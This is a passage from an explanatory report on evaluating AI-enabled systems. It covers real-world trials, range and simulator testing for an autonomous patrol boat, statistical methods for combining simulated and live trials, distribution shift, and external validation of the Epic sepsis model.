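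The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Suppose a company wants to try a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It has to submit a plan for approval, obtain the patients' informed consent, and ensure that staff can reverse or ignore the tool's output. The test can last six months and may be extended once for another six. These protections are reasonable but limit what the test can show. The trial may leave out some of the most urgent cases because unconscious patients cannot consent, and a six-month trial that starts in April misses the winter.

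*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July. They postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Companies therefore have more time to gather evidence, but less immediate pressure to do so.

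Test environments for office and consumer software usually lack real users. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. They argue that benchmarks treat differences between users as noise, even though those differences can determine whether a deployment succeeds. For example, two people may phrase the same request differently, and one may check the answer while the other copies it into a report.

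FRAME would have thousands of remote participants use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe what they did, including when they gave up. Its software would record how many steps they took, whether they overrode the system's advice, and whether they returned to their old way of working. A script would also run the same tasks on the same systems without people, and comparing the two sets of results would give some idea of how much human behaviour changes the outcome. A "metrics hub" would then turn the results into published indicators, such as how much rework a tool causes.

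The proposal fills a gap because most organisations cannot afford such trials themselves. Its main limitation is that it uses stand-ins for real tasks. A transport company could learn how participants handle an invented delay, but not how its own dispatchers behave at the end of a night shift with passengers waiting. People cannot report errors they did not notice, so the software records and expert checks matter more than the participants' own accounts. FRAME was still under development when Schwartz and Waters described it, and they reported no trial results.

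### Choosing where to test

The choice is usually between a range, a public setting, and the site of a partner who already does similar work.

| | Test range | Public setting | Partner's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the patrol boat | A closed stretch of coast | The harbour approaches | A launch that carries harbour pilots to ships |
| What it costs | Booking fees, target craft, crews, travel and waiting for a slot | Permits, insurance, a safety crew, and some risk to people who did not volunteer | The partner's staff time, an agreement about data, and some loss of control |
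| What it shows best | Dangerous or jammed encounters, repeated on demand | How strangers behave, and how often each condition occurs | How the equipment copes with daily work and typical users |
| What it cannot show | Whether strangers behave like test crews | How the boat responds to jamming, or to rare events that happen not to occur | How the boat would do elsewhere, or what it would do if it were steering |

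A sensible rule is to take the weakest important claim in the assurance case and find the cheapest setting that could prove it wrong. For the patrol boat, the claim to test is that its detector works in real fog at night. The coastguard can test this without the patrol boat by fitting the camera, radar and detector to the pilots' launch, which goes out in most weather, and letting the human crew steer.

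The requirement covers nine combinations of night and thick fog, which need at least 45 encounters each, or 405 in all. If the launch went out on 40 foggy nights a year and passed five small craft each time, it would collect 200 encounters a year and take about two years to reach 405. Fitting the equipment to two more vessels with similar routes would cut the time to about eight months. It would take longer in practice, because most encounters would fall in the more common combinations and encounters on the same night would not be independent. But it would take only weeks to discover that a detector misses half the craft in fog.

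The launch cannot show whether the boat turns away in time. To test that, the coastguard needs a range with remote-controlled dinghies, where it can also jam the boat's navigation and test the emergency stop. Harbour trials should come last, with a crew aboard at first, because by then the testers will know how the boat fails and can decide when the crew must intervene.

A hospital could test a triage tool by running it on arriving patients without showing staff the results. This would test how well the tool ranks patients, but not how nurses respond to the rankings. A simulated emergency department could test the nurses' response without risk to patients.

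### Whether the shortage is really one of sites

The US already has large ranges, but some specialists think rules prevent testers from using them well. CNAS recommends broader test safety policies for autonomous systems because their risk to human life differs from that of crewed equipment. If an uncrewed boat sinks on an empty range, only the boat is lost, but a range that applies the rules for crewed vessels may still forbid the trial. The argument is weaker where an autonomous system could leave the range and endanger people outside it.

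Programmes may also lack access to a suitable environment that already exists. The Joint Simulation Environment, which the Pentagon built to test the F-35 fighter, contains models of enemy weapons that other programmes could use, but in 2021 the National Academies found no clear mechanism for sharing them. A programme without access has to build its own models or do without.

Ranges can also waste the time they have when data moves slowly, because evaluators often need one day's data to choose the next day's tests. The executive test director of the Army's test command told the National Academies that ranges lacked the infrastructure to move data between them at the required speed. Another speaker recalled an Army test facility where staff struggled to keep track of paper copies of results. This testimony is from 2021, and some ranges may have improved since, but DOT&E still asked for better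 data systems in its fiscal 2025 report.

Staff are also scarce. DOT&E wants more people with skills in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. Without these people, nobody would have time to analyse the recordings from a new range. DOT&E also plans to study the effect of recent cuts to the testing workforce, including cuts to its own office.

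The physical shortage is still real, since neither new rules nor more authorised users would provide more enemy radars or airspace. The main constraint probably depends on the system. For a single patrol boat or ground robot, revised safety rules and a portable kit could open up many existing sites within months. For a large group of drones that must operate under jamming, the Pentagon also needs more space, frequencies and equipment than it has. If ranges published the requests they turned down and their reasons, the Pentagon could see how many tests each constraint stops.

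## Using simulation, and knowing when to trust it

A simulator can create conditions that the coastguard would otherwise wait months for, such as a rough, foggy night with a dozen small craft nearby. It can repeat them exactly, without endangering anyone. However, simulator tests directly show only how the boat behaves in the simulator, so the coastguard needs separate evidence that it would behave the same way at sea.

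The National Academies note that engineers can also use simulation to find how narrowly a system succeeded, whereas a live test mostly gives a yes-or-no result for one occasion. If the boat clears a skiff by 105 metres in a live test, a thousand simulated reruns with slightly different waves might bring it inside the 100-metre limit a third of the time.

### From pure simulation to live trials

Engineers usually replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones in stages.

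| Stage | What is real | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Nothing | Thousands of encounters an hour, before the boat exists | Results depend on assumed performance |
| Software in the loop | The boat's own software, on ordinary computers | The detector's actual reactions to simulated pictures | Camera and radar data realistic enough for the detector |
| Hardware in the loop | The software, the onboard computer and perhaps the radar or steering gear | Delays, overheating and lost messages | Special rigs that run no faster than real time |
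| Live, virtual and constructive testing | The boat at sea and its operators, with some simulated traffic | Real waves, engines and people in dangerous encounters | A range, crews and a fast network |

In a pure simulation, engineers enter a figure for the detector, such as a 95 per cent chance of spotting a craft within 800 metres. They can find out early whether that would give the boat time to turn, but however many runs they do, they can't discover that the real detector manages only 60 per cent. Software-in-the-loop testing can reveal this if the simulated pictures are good enough. Adding the hardware may then show that the detector takes half a second per picture on the boat's small computer.

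Each stage is slower than the one before. If an encounter lasts five minutes, 10,000 encounters take 35 days on one hardware rig. A hundred ordinary computers running the software at the same speed would finish them overnight.

In live, virtual and constructive testing, "live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people using simulated equipment. On a closed stretch of water, the real boat could meet a simulated dinghy steered by a volunteer ashore and a simulated fishing fleet controlled by a computer. The volunteer could panic and turn the wrong way without risking drowning.

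The hard part is adding a simulated dinghy to the boat's sensor data. Testers can insert it into the camera image and the radar signal, but they have to do so realistically and within a fraction of a second. If they instead send the boat's software a message that there is a dinghy ahead, they test the steering but not the detector, which is the part most in doubt.

The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems recommends extensive simulation and this mixed testing. The stages work best together. The programme of ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a professional meeting for testers, lists a talk by Kerianne Hobbs of the Aerospace Corporation on combining mixed testing with hardware in the loop and automatic watchdogs.

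A detailed simulator can hold up a programme. Integrating the many models in the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment took so long that it delayed the aircraft's operational testing and the decision on full-rate production. The simulator also arrived too late to help with early design. The National Academies therefore want a separate office to build and maintain shared simulations for each important kind of warfare before individual programmes need them.

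### Checking a simulator for one stated use

Testers can validate a simulator only for a stated use. For the coastguard, this might be "to estimate how close the boat comes to small craft, by day and by night, with version 4 of the detector". The testers run a set of encounters at sea and record the waves, the light and the track of every craft. They rebuild each encounter in the simulator, run the same software version through it, and compare the results in pairs. An invented set of results might look like this:

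| Conditions | Pairs | Average closest distance at sea | In the simulator | Same verdict (pass or fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 30 | 142 m | 145 m | 29 of 30 |
| Clear night | 20 | 131 m | 138 m | 18 of 20 |
| Daytime fog | 10 | 104 m | 133 m | 5 of 10 |

The simulated and real results match in 52 of 60 encounters (87 per cent), but in fog they match only half the time, and the simulated boat keeps much further away than the real one. The coastguard should accept the simulator for clear weather, record that it fails in fog, and make no claim about foggy nights, because it has no simulated and real encounters to compare for those conditions.

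The comparison uses distances and verdicts because a simulated scene can look right to a person and still make the boat behave differently from how it would in the real scene. Robotics researchers use a similar test. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats the simulator SIMPLER as the reference point because SIMPLER's developers judge simulated evaluations by their agreement with trials on real robots.

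Matching real trials to simulated ones is difficult because a real robot can succeed and then fail from the same starting position. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They gave the real and simulated arms the same random seed, ran 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real one, and averaged the results. They also adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the simulated arm's success rate. A tester who relied on the simulator's results alone should avoid that last step, because it could make the task look too easy. Adjusting the lighting to match one set of real trials and then checking it against another set would be safer.

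Testers can check how well a simulator reproduces rare events by comparing simulated rates with real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a traffic simulator trained to imitate human drivers at one roundabout. The simulated drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the types and severity of their crashes matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. These results are good evidence that the simulator reproduces human driving at that roundabout, but they don't establish how human drivers there would react to a driverless car that brakes unexpectedly.

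In defence, different organisations often hold the two halves of each pair. Seif and colleagues point out that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers have different aims and work at different levels of realism, so their results are hard to combine. The coastguard could ask in the original contract for the developer's simulator and the right to run it.

### Why a simulator can suit one model and mislead on another

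Two detectors can use different details of the same picture. One might recognise a kayak by the shape of its hull and another by the glint of wet paddles. If the simulator renders hulls well but leaves out the glint, it will predict the first detector's performance accurately and underestimate the second's. Testers therefore have to check the simulator's accuracy separately for each model, and again after retraining.

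*PrimeSim* (2026) shows that a simulator's errors can depend on the policy being tested (a policy is the learned program that chooses a robot's actions). The paper checks one simulator against another, using eight robot-arm policies whose success rates ranged from 29 to 85 per cent. The simulator being checked followed the general trend, with a correlation of 0.91, but its errors grew as the policies improved. It underrated the best three by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 percentage points. A developer who had checked it only on weak early versions would have had little warning of these errors. Because the reference was also a simulator, the experiment doesn't show how large the errors would be against real robots.

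The choice of test conditions can matter as much as the model. Badithela and colleagues tested one policy from four starting positions and found a moderate correlation of 0.59 between real and simulated scores. When they left out the fourth position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.05. The simulator mostly captured this difference in difficulty and could not predict which attempts would go better among the three easier positions.

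A boat simulator could have the same weakness. Its results might correlate well with sea trials over the whole domain because it captures that fog is harder than sunshine, even if it can't predict which encounters in fog will go wrong. Testers should calculate the correlation separately within each important condition.

### Combining simulated and live trials

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of live trials needed to estimate an average, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a standard statistical method called control variates. The tester runs n encounters both live and in simulation, and k more in simulation only. The estimate is

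live average + β × (average of the simulation-only runs − simulated average of the pairs)

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. Say the coastguard has 38 pairs, in which the boat's closest distance averages 130 metres at sea and 150 metres in simulation. Across 10,000 other simulated encounters the average is 160 metres. The simulator is evidently too generous, but it also indicates that the 38 encounters were harder than usual. With β at 0.9, the estimate is 130 + 0.9 × (160 − 150), or 139 metres.

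Luo and colleagues show that, with the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is the variance from n live trials alone multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the live and simulated results. When simulated runs are plentiful, k / (k + n) is close to 1, so the tester needs only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the live trials. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 19 per cent, and at 0.5 it is 75 per cent. If the coastguard would otherwise need 200 live encounters, it needs the following numbers of pairs.

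| Correlation | Plentiful simulated runs | 1,000 simulated runs | 200 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 38 | 45 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 102 | 112 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 157 | 174 |

The weight β also has to suit the correlation. If the coastguard sets it to 1, and the live and simulated results are equally spread out, the saving hardly changes at a correlation of 0.9 but disappears at 0.5. Below 0.5, the estimate would be worse than one that ignored the simulator.

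Published experiments cover nearly the whole range of correlations.

| Experiment | Correlation | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, cars at intersections | 0.995 | 83% |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with a single-task policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with a general policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, three positions | About −0.05 | None |
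| Luo and colleagues, four-legged robot | 0.07 | Almost none |

In the driving experiment, 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulated one, estimated the closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives alone. The simulator rebuilt drives recorded with the same driving policy. Simulated drives would probably match real ones less closely for a new policy that left the recorded path sooner.

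At a correlation of 0.72, the formula predicts a saving of about half the live robot-arm trials, but Badithela and colleagues saved about a quarter. One reason is that they used wider confidence intervals, which remain valid for small samples. Their caution has some justification. When they used one simulator in place of reality, so that they knew the true answer, the intervals from control variates could miss it more often than stated.

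A weak correlation between simulated and real results can sometimes be improved. For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. With that correlation, 145 pairs of simulated and live runs are as good as 200 live runs alone. But training the model took another 50 pairs, so the total reduction was five live runs.

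The pairs should also be a random sample of the conditions in the simulation-only runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies a similar correction to delicate robot tasks, first lists all the test situations and then randomly picks which to run live. If the coastguard collected all its pairs on calm days, it would be correcting its storm simulations with data from calm weather.

### Searching for rare failures

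An average distance says little about collisions. If the boat collides in one encounter in 10,000, a tester could let the simulator produce encounters as often as they occur in life and count the collisions. The number of runs required is

N = (1 − p) / (p × e²)

where p is the failure rate and e is the standard error as a fraction of that rate. For a rate of 0.0001 and an error of 10 per cent, this gives about a million runs, of which about 100 end in a collision. To be 95 per cent sure of coming within 10 per cent, the tester needs nearly four million.

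Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulator and giving each one less weight. Suppose the boat collides only when a paddler turns late across its bow. Paddlers do this in one encounter in 1,000, and the boat then hits the kayak one time in ten. The tester makes the late turn happen in half of the simulated encounters, 500 times as often as in reality, and counts each collision as 1/500. About 5 per cent of runs now end in a collision, and 1,900 runs give the same precision as a million without importance sampling.

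This works only if the tester has guessed right about where the danger is. If the boat also collides in one in 10,000 of the other encounters, for a reason nobody has thought of, the true rate is twice as high. Only about 950 of the 1,900 runs are ordinary encounters, and there is a 91 per cent chance that the second fault appears in none of them. In that case the tester would report half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

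Adaptive search relies less on a first guess because each result helps choose the next run. If a slightly later turn brings the kayak closer, the next run uses an even later one. The search can find failures nobody listed, but it needs near misses to guide it, and a learned detector may fail without producing any. It also produces a list of failures rather than a failure rate, unless the tester tracks how likely each encounter is in real life.

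Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, combined learning with importance sampling for cars. Simulating ordinary traffic would have required hundreds of millions of miles, so they trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one, and to drive normally otherwise. They report that this greatly reduced the miles required without biasing the estimated crash rate, meaning that the estimate agrees with what ordinary simulated traffic would have given. The estimate is accurate for real roads only if the simulated traffic accurately represents real traffic.

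Testers can also start from recorded driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing cases from a very large study of everyday driving, aiming for a set that is representative but still covers high-risk cases. Those aims conflict when the set is small, because a representative sample of a hundred drives would contain hardly any near-crashes.

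### Simulators that learn

Developers can now train the simulator as well, using recordings. Such a simulator, called a world model, predicts what will happen next, often as video, if a robot or car takes a given action. It can be much quicker to set up for a new place because nobody has to build each scene by hand.

The RoboArena leaderboard ranks policies by their performance on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reran RoboArena's tests inside a world model and had a language model score the results. This took about 100 hours on a high-end AI chip. Across eight policies, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard.

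This strongly supports using such a simulator to choose between policies. But 0.989 is a correlation between average results for eight policies, and the formula for reducing the number of live trials uses the correlation between simulated and live results on individual trials of one policy. A simulator could rank all eight policies correctly without predicting which trials any of them will fail.

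Other results from 2026 are less secure. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations with real-robot results on four tasks, but its starting positions came from the simulator's training conditions. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. That comparison used only five real runs for each task and policy. For a policy that succeeds half the time, a success rate estimated from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

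*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for these simulators. At the first level, the video only looks plausible. At the second, the scene responds to the policy's actions. At the third, the developers state the conditions and length of time for which the simulator is valid, and it will not run outside those limits. At the fourth, testers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure. At the fifth, simulated results predict real ones within the stated limits, and results count as evidence for an assurance case only at this level.

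They tried the lower levels on two driving simulators, using 400 clips and eight commanded manoeuvres.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Difference from real video, motion-sensitive measure (lower is better) | 52 | 86 |
| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
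| Longest tested time with an average error under half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video, but Epona followed commands better, so a tester cannot infer one quality from the other. Two models are too few to show that the two qualities generally conflict. The time limits are also short. A car braking hard from 50 kilometres an hour takes about two seconds to stop, and Vista's path would become unreliable before then.

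Part of the problem is that most of the recordings used to train a world model show ordinary human driving, with few examples of a car swerving late or braking for no reason. A faulty policy may do these things, so the simulator's predictions are weakest when the tester needs them. Oefinger and colleagues concede that no general method yet exists for detecting when a test has left the conditions covered by the training data, and that their levels may need reordering.

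### The circularity, and how far a few live trials go

Validating a simulator requires live trials in the conditions of interest, but developers usually want a simulator because they have too few of those trials. This is why the boat's assurance case is weakest on rough, foggy nights. Oefinger and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with a world model, because it generates futures that never happened, so there is no recording to check them against.

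Engineers can trust a simulation more readily when they understand the physics behind it. According to the National Academies, computer simulations play a leading role in certifying that US nuclear weapons remain safe and secure. Researchers can study the physics and materials science behind those simulations separately in a laboratory. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting how a learned detector will react to simulated fog.

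The usual reply is that a few well-chosen live trials can be enough. The National Academies recommend using the simulator to find which uncertain quantities affect its results most, then measuring those in live tests. The coastguard might find that the boat's simulated failure rate varies from 1 to 12 per cent depending on the detector's range in fog, but barely changes with wave height. It would then use its few foggy nights to measure that range from the pilots' launch, and rely on the simulator for the effect of waves.

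Combining simulated and live results can reduce the number of live trials needed to estimate an average, but some are still required. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, as few as 38 live encounters can give the same precision as 200 without simulation. But the correlation is itself uncertain. With 20 pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96, so the live trials required could be anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent of the original number.

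A sensitivity study varies only the quantities that somebody has modelled. If nobody thought of droplets on the camera lens, the study will not direct a live test towards them. Some live trials should therefore be random, even though each is likely to teach less than a targeted one. The random trials are also the ones the coastguard can use to correct an average.

A few live trials cannot check a simulator's estimate of a rare failure rate. If the simulator gives a collision rate of one in 10,000 encounters, then by the trial-count formula testers need about 30,000 live encounters without a collision to confirm that the rate is no higher. At ten encounters a day, that would take more than eight years. Testers can instead check the parts of the estimate, such as how often paddlers turn late, how long detection takes and how quickly the boat responds, but they then have to assume that the parts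 combine at sea as they do in the simulator.

Retraining can also invalidate the pairs, because those collected with version 4 of the detector may not hold for version 5. Replaying the recorded encounters with the new version preserves only part of the pairs' value, because the skippers in the recordings cannot react to what it does.

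## How training data shape behaviour, and why this is hard to study

Version 5 of the patrol boat's detector finds kayaks in fog that version 4 missed. Between the two versions, the developer added 20,000 pictures of fog, fitted a better camera and hired a new firm to label the images. The coastguard wants boats in a second harbour and needs to know which of the three changes helped before it pays for more data.

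The general question is which properties of the training data cause which behaviour in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the specification of a learned component, so this question is as basic as asking which line of a conventional specification produced a given function. With a good answer, developers would know what data to collect, and testers would know where to use their few live trials.

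Developers usually check a model by setting aside a random part of their data before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. The score estimates how well the model will do on more data from the same source. It gives little indication of why the model does well, because the held-out data has the same peculiarities as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical markings doctors had drawn in ink around lesions they judged cancerous. The markings also appeared in the held-out photographs, so relying on them raised the score, even though patients whom no doctor has examined yet would not have them.

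### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for what the sensors record and y for the right answer. The data a model meets follow a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training or testing and use. Researchers distinguish three simple cases by the factor that changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | The patrol boat |
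|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | The right answer for each input | The second harbour has more fog |
| The labels, P(y) | How each kind of object looks | Small craft are rarer in winter |
| The relation, P(y given x) | Possibly the inputs themselves | The harbour authority lays orange buoys, so a distant orange speck is no longer usually a kayak |

A shift in the inputs can change which of two detectors is better. Say one detector misses 1 per cent of craft in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, while the other misses 3 per cent in both. If 5 per cent of encounters in a harbour happen in fog, the first misses about 2 per cent overall and is the better choice. If 20 per cent happen in fog, it misses 4.8 per cent and the second is better. A coastguard with separate results for clear weather and fog can work this out for any harbour without a new trial.

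Label shift, a change in how often each class occurs, can change the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of craft and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of empty scenes. If a tenth of scenes contain a craft, 83 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one scene in a hundred does, the figure drops to 31 per cent, although the detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged.

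A change in the relation between pictures and their correct answers is the hardest to deal with. The pictures may look the same as before, so somebody has to go and find out what the orange specks are. Old recordings then do harm, because a system trained on them learns the old answer and a test that uses them marks that answer correct. In practice, moving a system from one place to another usually involves all three kinds of change.

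### The re-collected ImageNet test

Test data can shift even when researchers try to prevent it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They took pictures with similar upload dates from the same website and gave paid online workers very similar instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent. On a second new test set, for a smaller collection called CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

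Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new ImageNet test because its pictures were a little harder. Developers had tuned their models against the old pictures for years and might have fitted them to those pictures in particular. If that had caused the drop, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older models, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one.

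They also showed how much accuracy depends on which pictures are selected. At least ten workers looked at each candidate picture, and the team used the share who accepted its label to measure how easy it was. The team then built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures, using a different rule for that share each time. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 percentage points below that on the original test to 2.1 points above it.

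*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then traced most of the drop to a statistical error. The replication team had matched new pictures to old ones by the workers' acceptance rate, but ten workers give only a rough estimate of that rate. The new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor pictures, so a candidate that eight workers in ten accepted was more likely to have been overrated by chance than an original picture with the same result. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers, who on average accepted 85.2 per cent of the originals and 80.7 per cent of the new pictures meant to match them. After correction, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

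After the correction, the models appear to perform better, but the process of building test sets appears less reliable. Careful researchers had full documentation and no changes in the world to account for, yet they produced a harder test than they intended and could not detect this from their own figures. A navy or a hospital that assembles its own test data should expect similar errors and should at least record how it chose each item.

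### Equal scores and different behaviour

Distribution shift is harder to handle because models trained on the same data often fail in different ways, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but have learned different things. Developers cannot distinguish these models by their scores, so which one they get depends on chance.

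In their main experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures with the same settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and other chance elements of training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, strongly distorted versions, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

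| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, any two copies had almost the same accuracy, but on average they gave different answers to 51 per cent of the pictures, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Two patrol boats could therefore have the same average accuracy in fog but miss different kayaks.

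The medical evidence is similar but smaller in scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similar and equally reliable probabilities for pictures from the four familiar cameras, but clearly different ones for pictures from the fifth. Only 287 pictures came from the fifth camera, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the effect. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker results, which D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory.

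Training several copies also helps to diagnose failures. If all of them fail in fog, the data probably lack something or contain something misleading, like the ink, and the developer needs different data. If only some fail, the data allow a good solution but also allow bad ones. Training ten copies and keeping the best may then be enough, but only if the developer can test them in real fog.

In the ImageNet study, by contrast, the old score predicted the new one very well because the models varied much more in quality. Recht and colleagues compared classifiers with scores from 21 to 83 per cent, and over that range a much better model is better nearly everywhere. The 50 copies all scored within a fraction of a point of each other. A held-out score is therefore a decent guide to whether a new generation of models beats an old one, but it doesn't help much in choosing which of several finalists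 to put on the boat.

Today's models are far larger than those in both experiments and learn from far more data, but there is some evidence that size alone does not solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a bigger classifier that had first been trained on a much larger collection of pictures. It was more accurate on every test, and classified 55.5 per cent of the pixelated pictures correctly, compared with 19.7 per cent for the smaller classifier. But the copies' accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on pictures with changed contrast, against 0.1 on ordinary ones. They found the same pattern in the language model BERT, whose copies did about equally well at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

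In 2025 a National Academies committee judged, without making new measurements, that detecting such shortcuts was still an open research problem and that standard learning methods break down when the data distribution changes. Repeating the 50-copy experiment on the largest current models would be extremely expensive, so the spread between copies is hardest to measure in the models people now use most.

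### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites had found an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

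In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis, and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. Citing earlier research, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that at the usual alert setting the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. At these rates, about 70 of every 1,000 stays would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 23 of them, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

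Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had defined it by billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but considers that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. In the terms used above, the relation between inputs and labels had changed, so a model could predict billing codes quite well and still be of little use to a nurse.

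The figure of 0.63 also comes from only one site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the same model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic's best figure. The meta-analysis pooled results covering more than 900,000 cases and arrived at 0.65, but almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so a single figure can't describe such a model's performance unless the hospital is named.

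Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It used a different kind of model, addressed earlier criticisms of the method, and let each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The study compared hospitals at the same detection rate, 60 per cent, and the table shows the drawbacks of that rate at each one.

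| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert setting needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

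The second version is clearly better. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second beat it at every hospital. Epic's own figures for the second version, 0.83 to 0.86, fall within the range that outsiders found. But the differences between hospitals remain large. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert setting of 37, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of cases. The model also gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who became septic before then. If they are counted, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

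The results may look better than they should because the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small.

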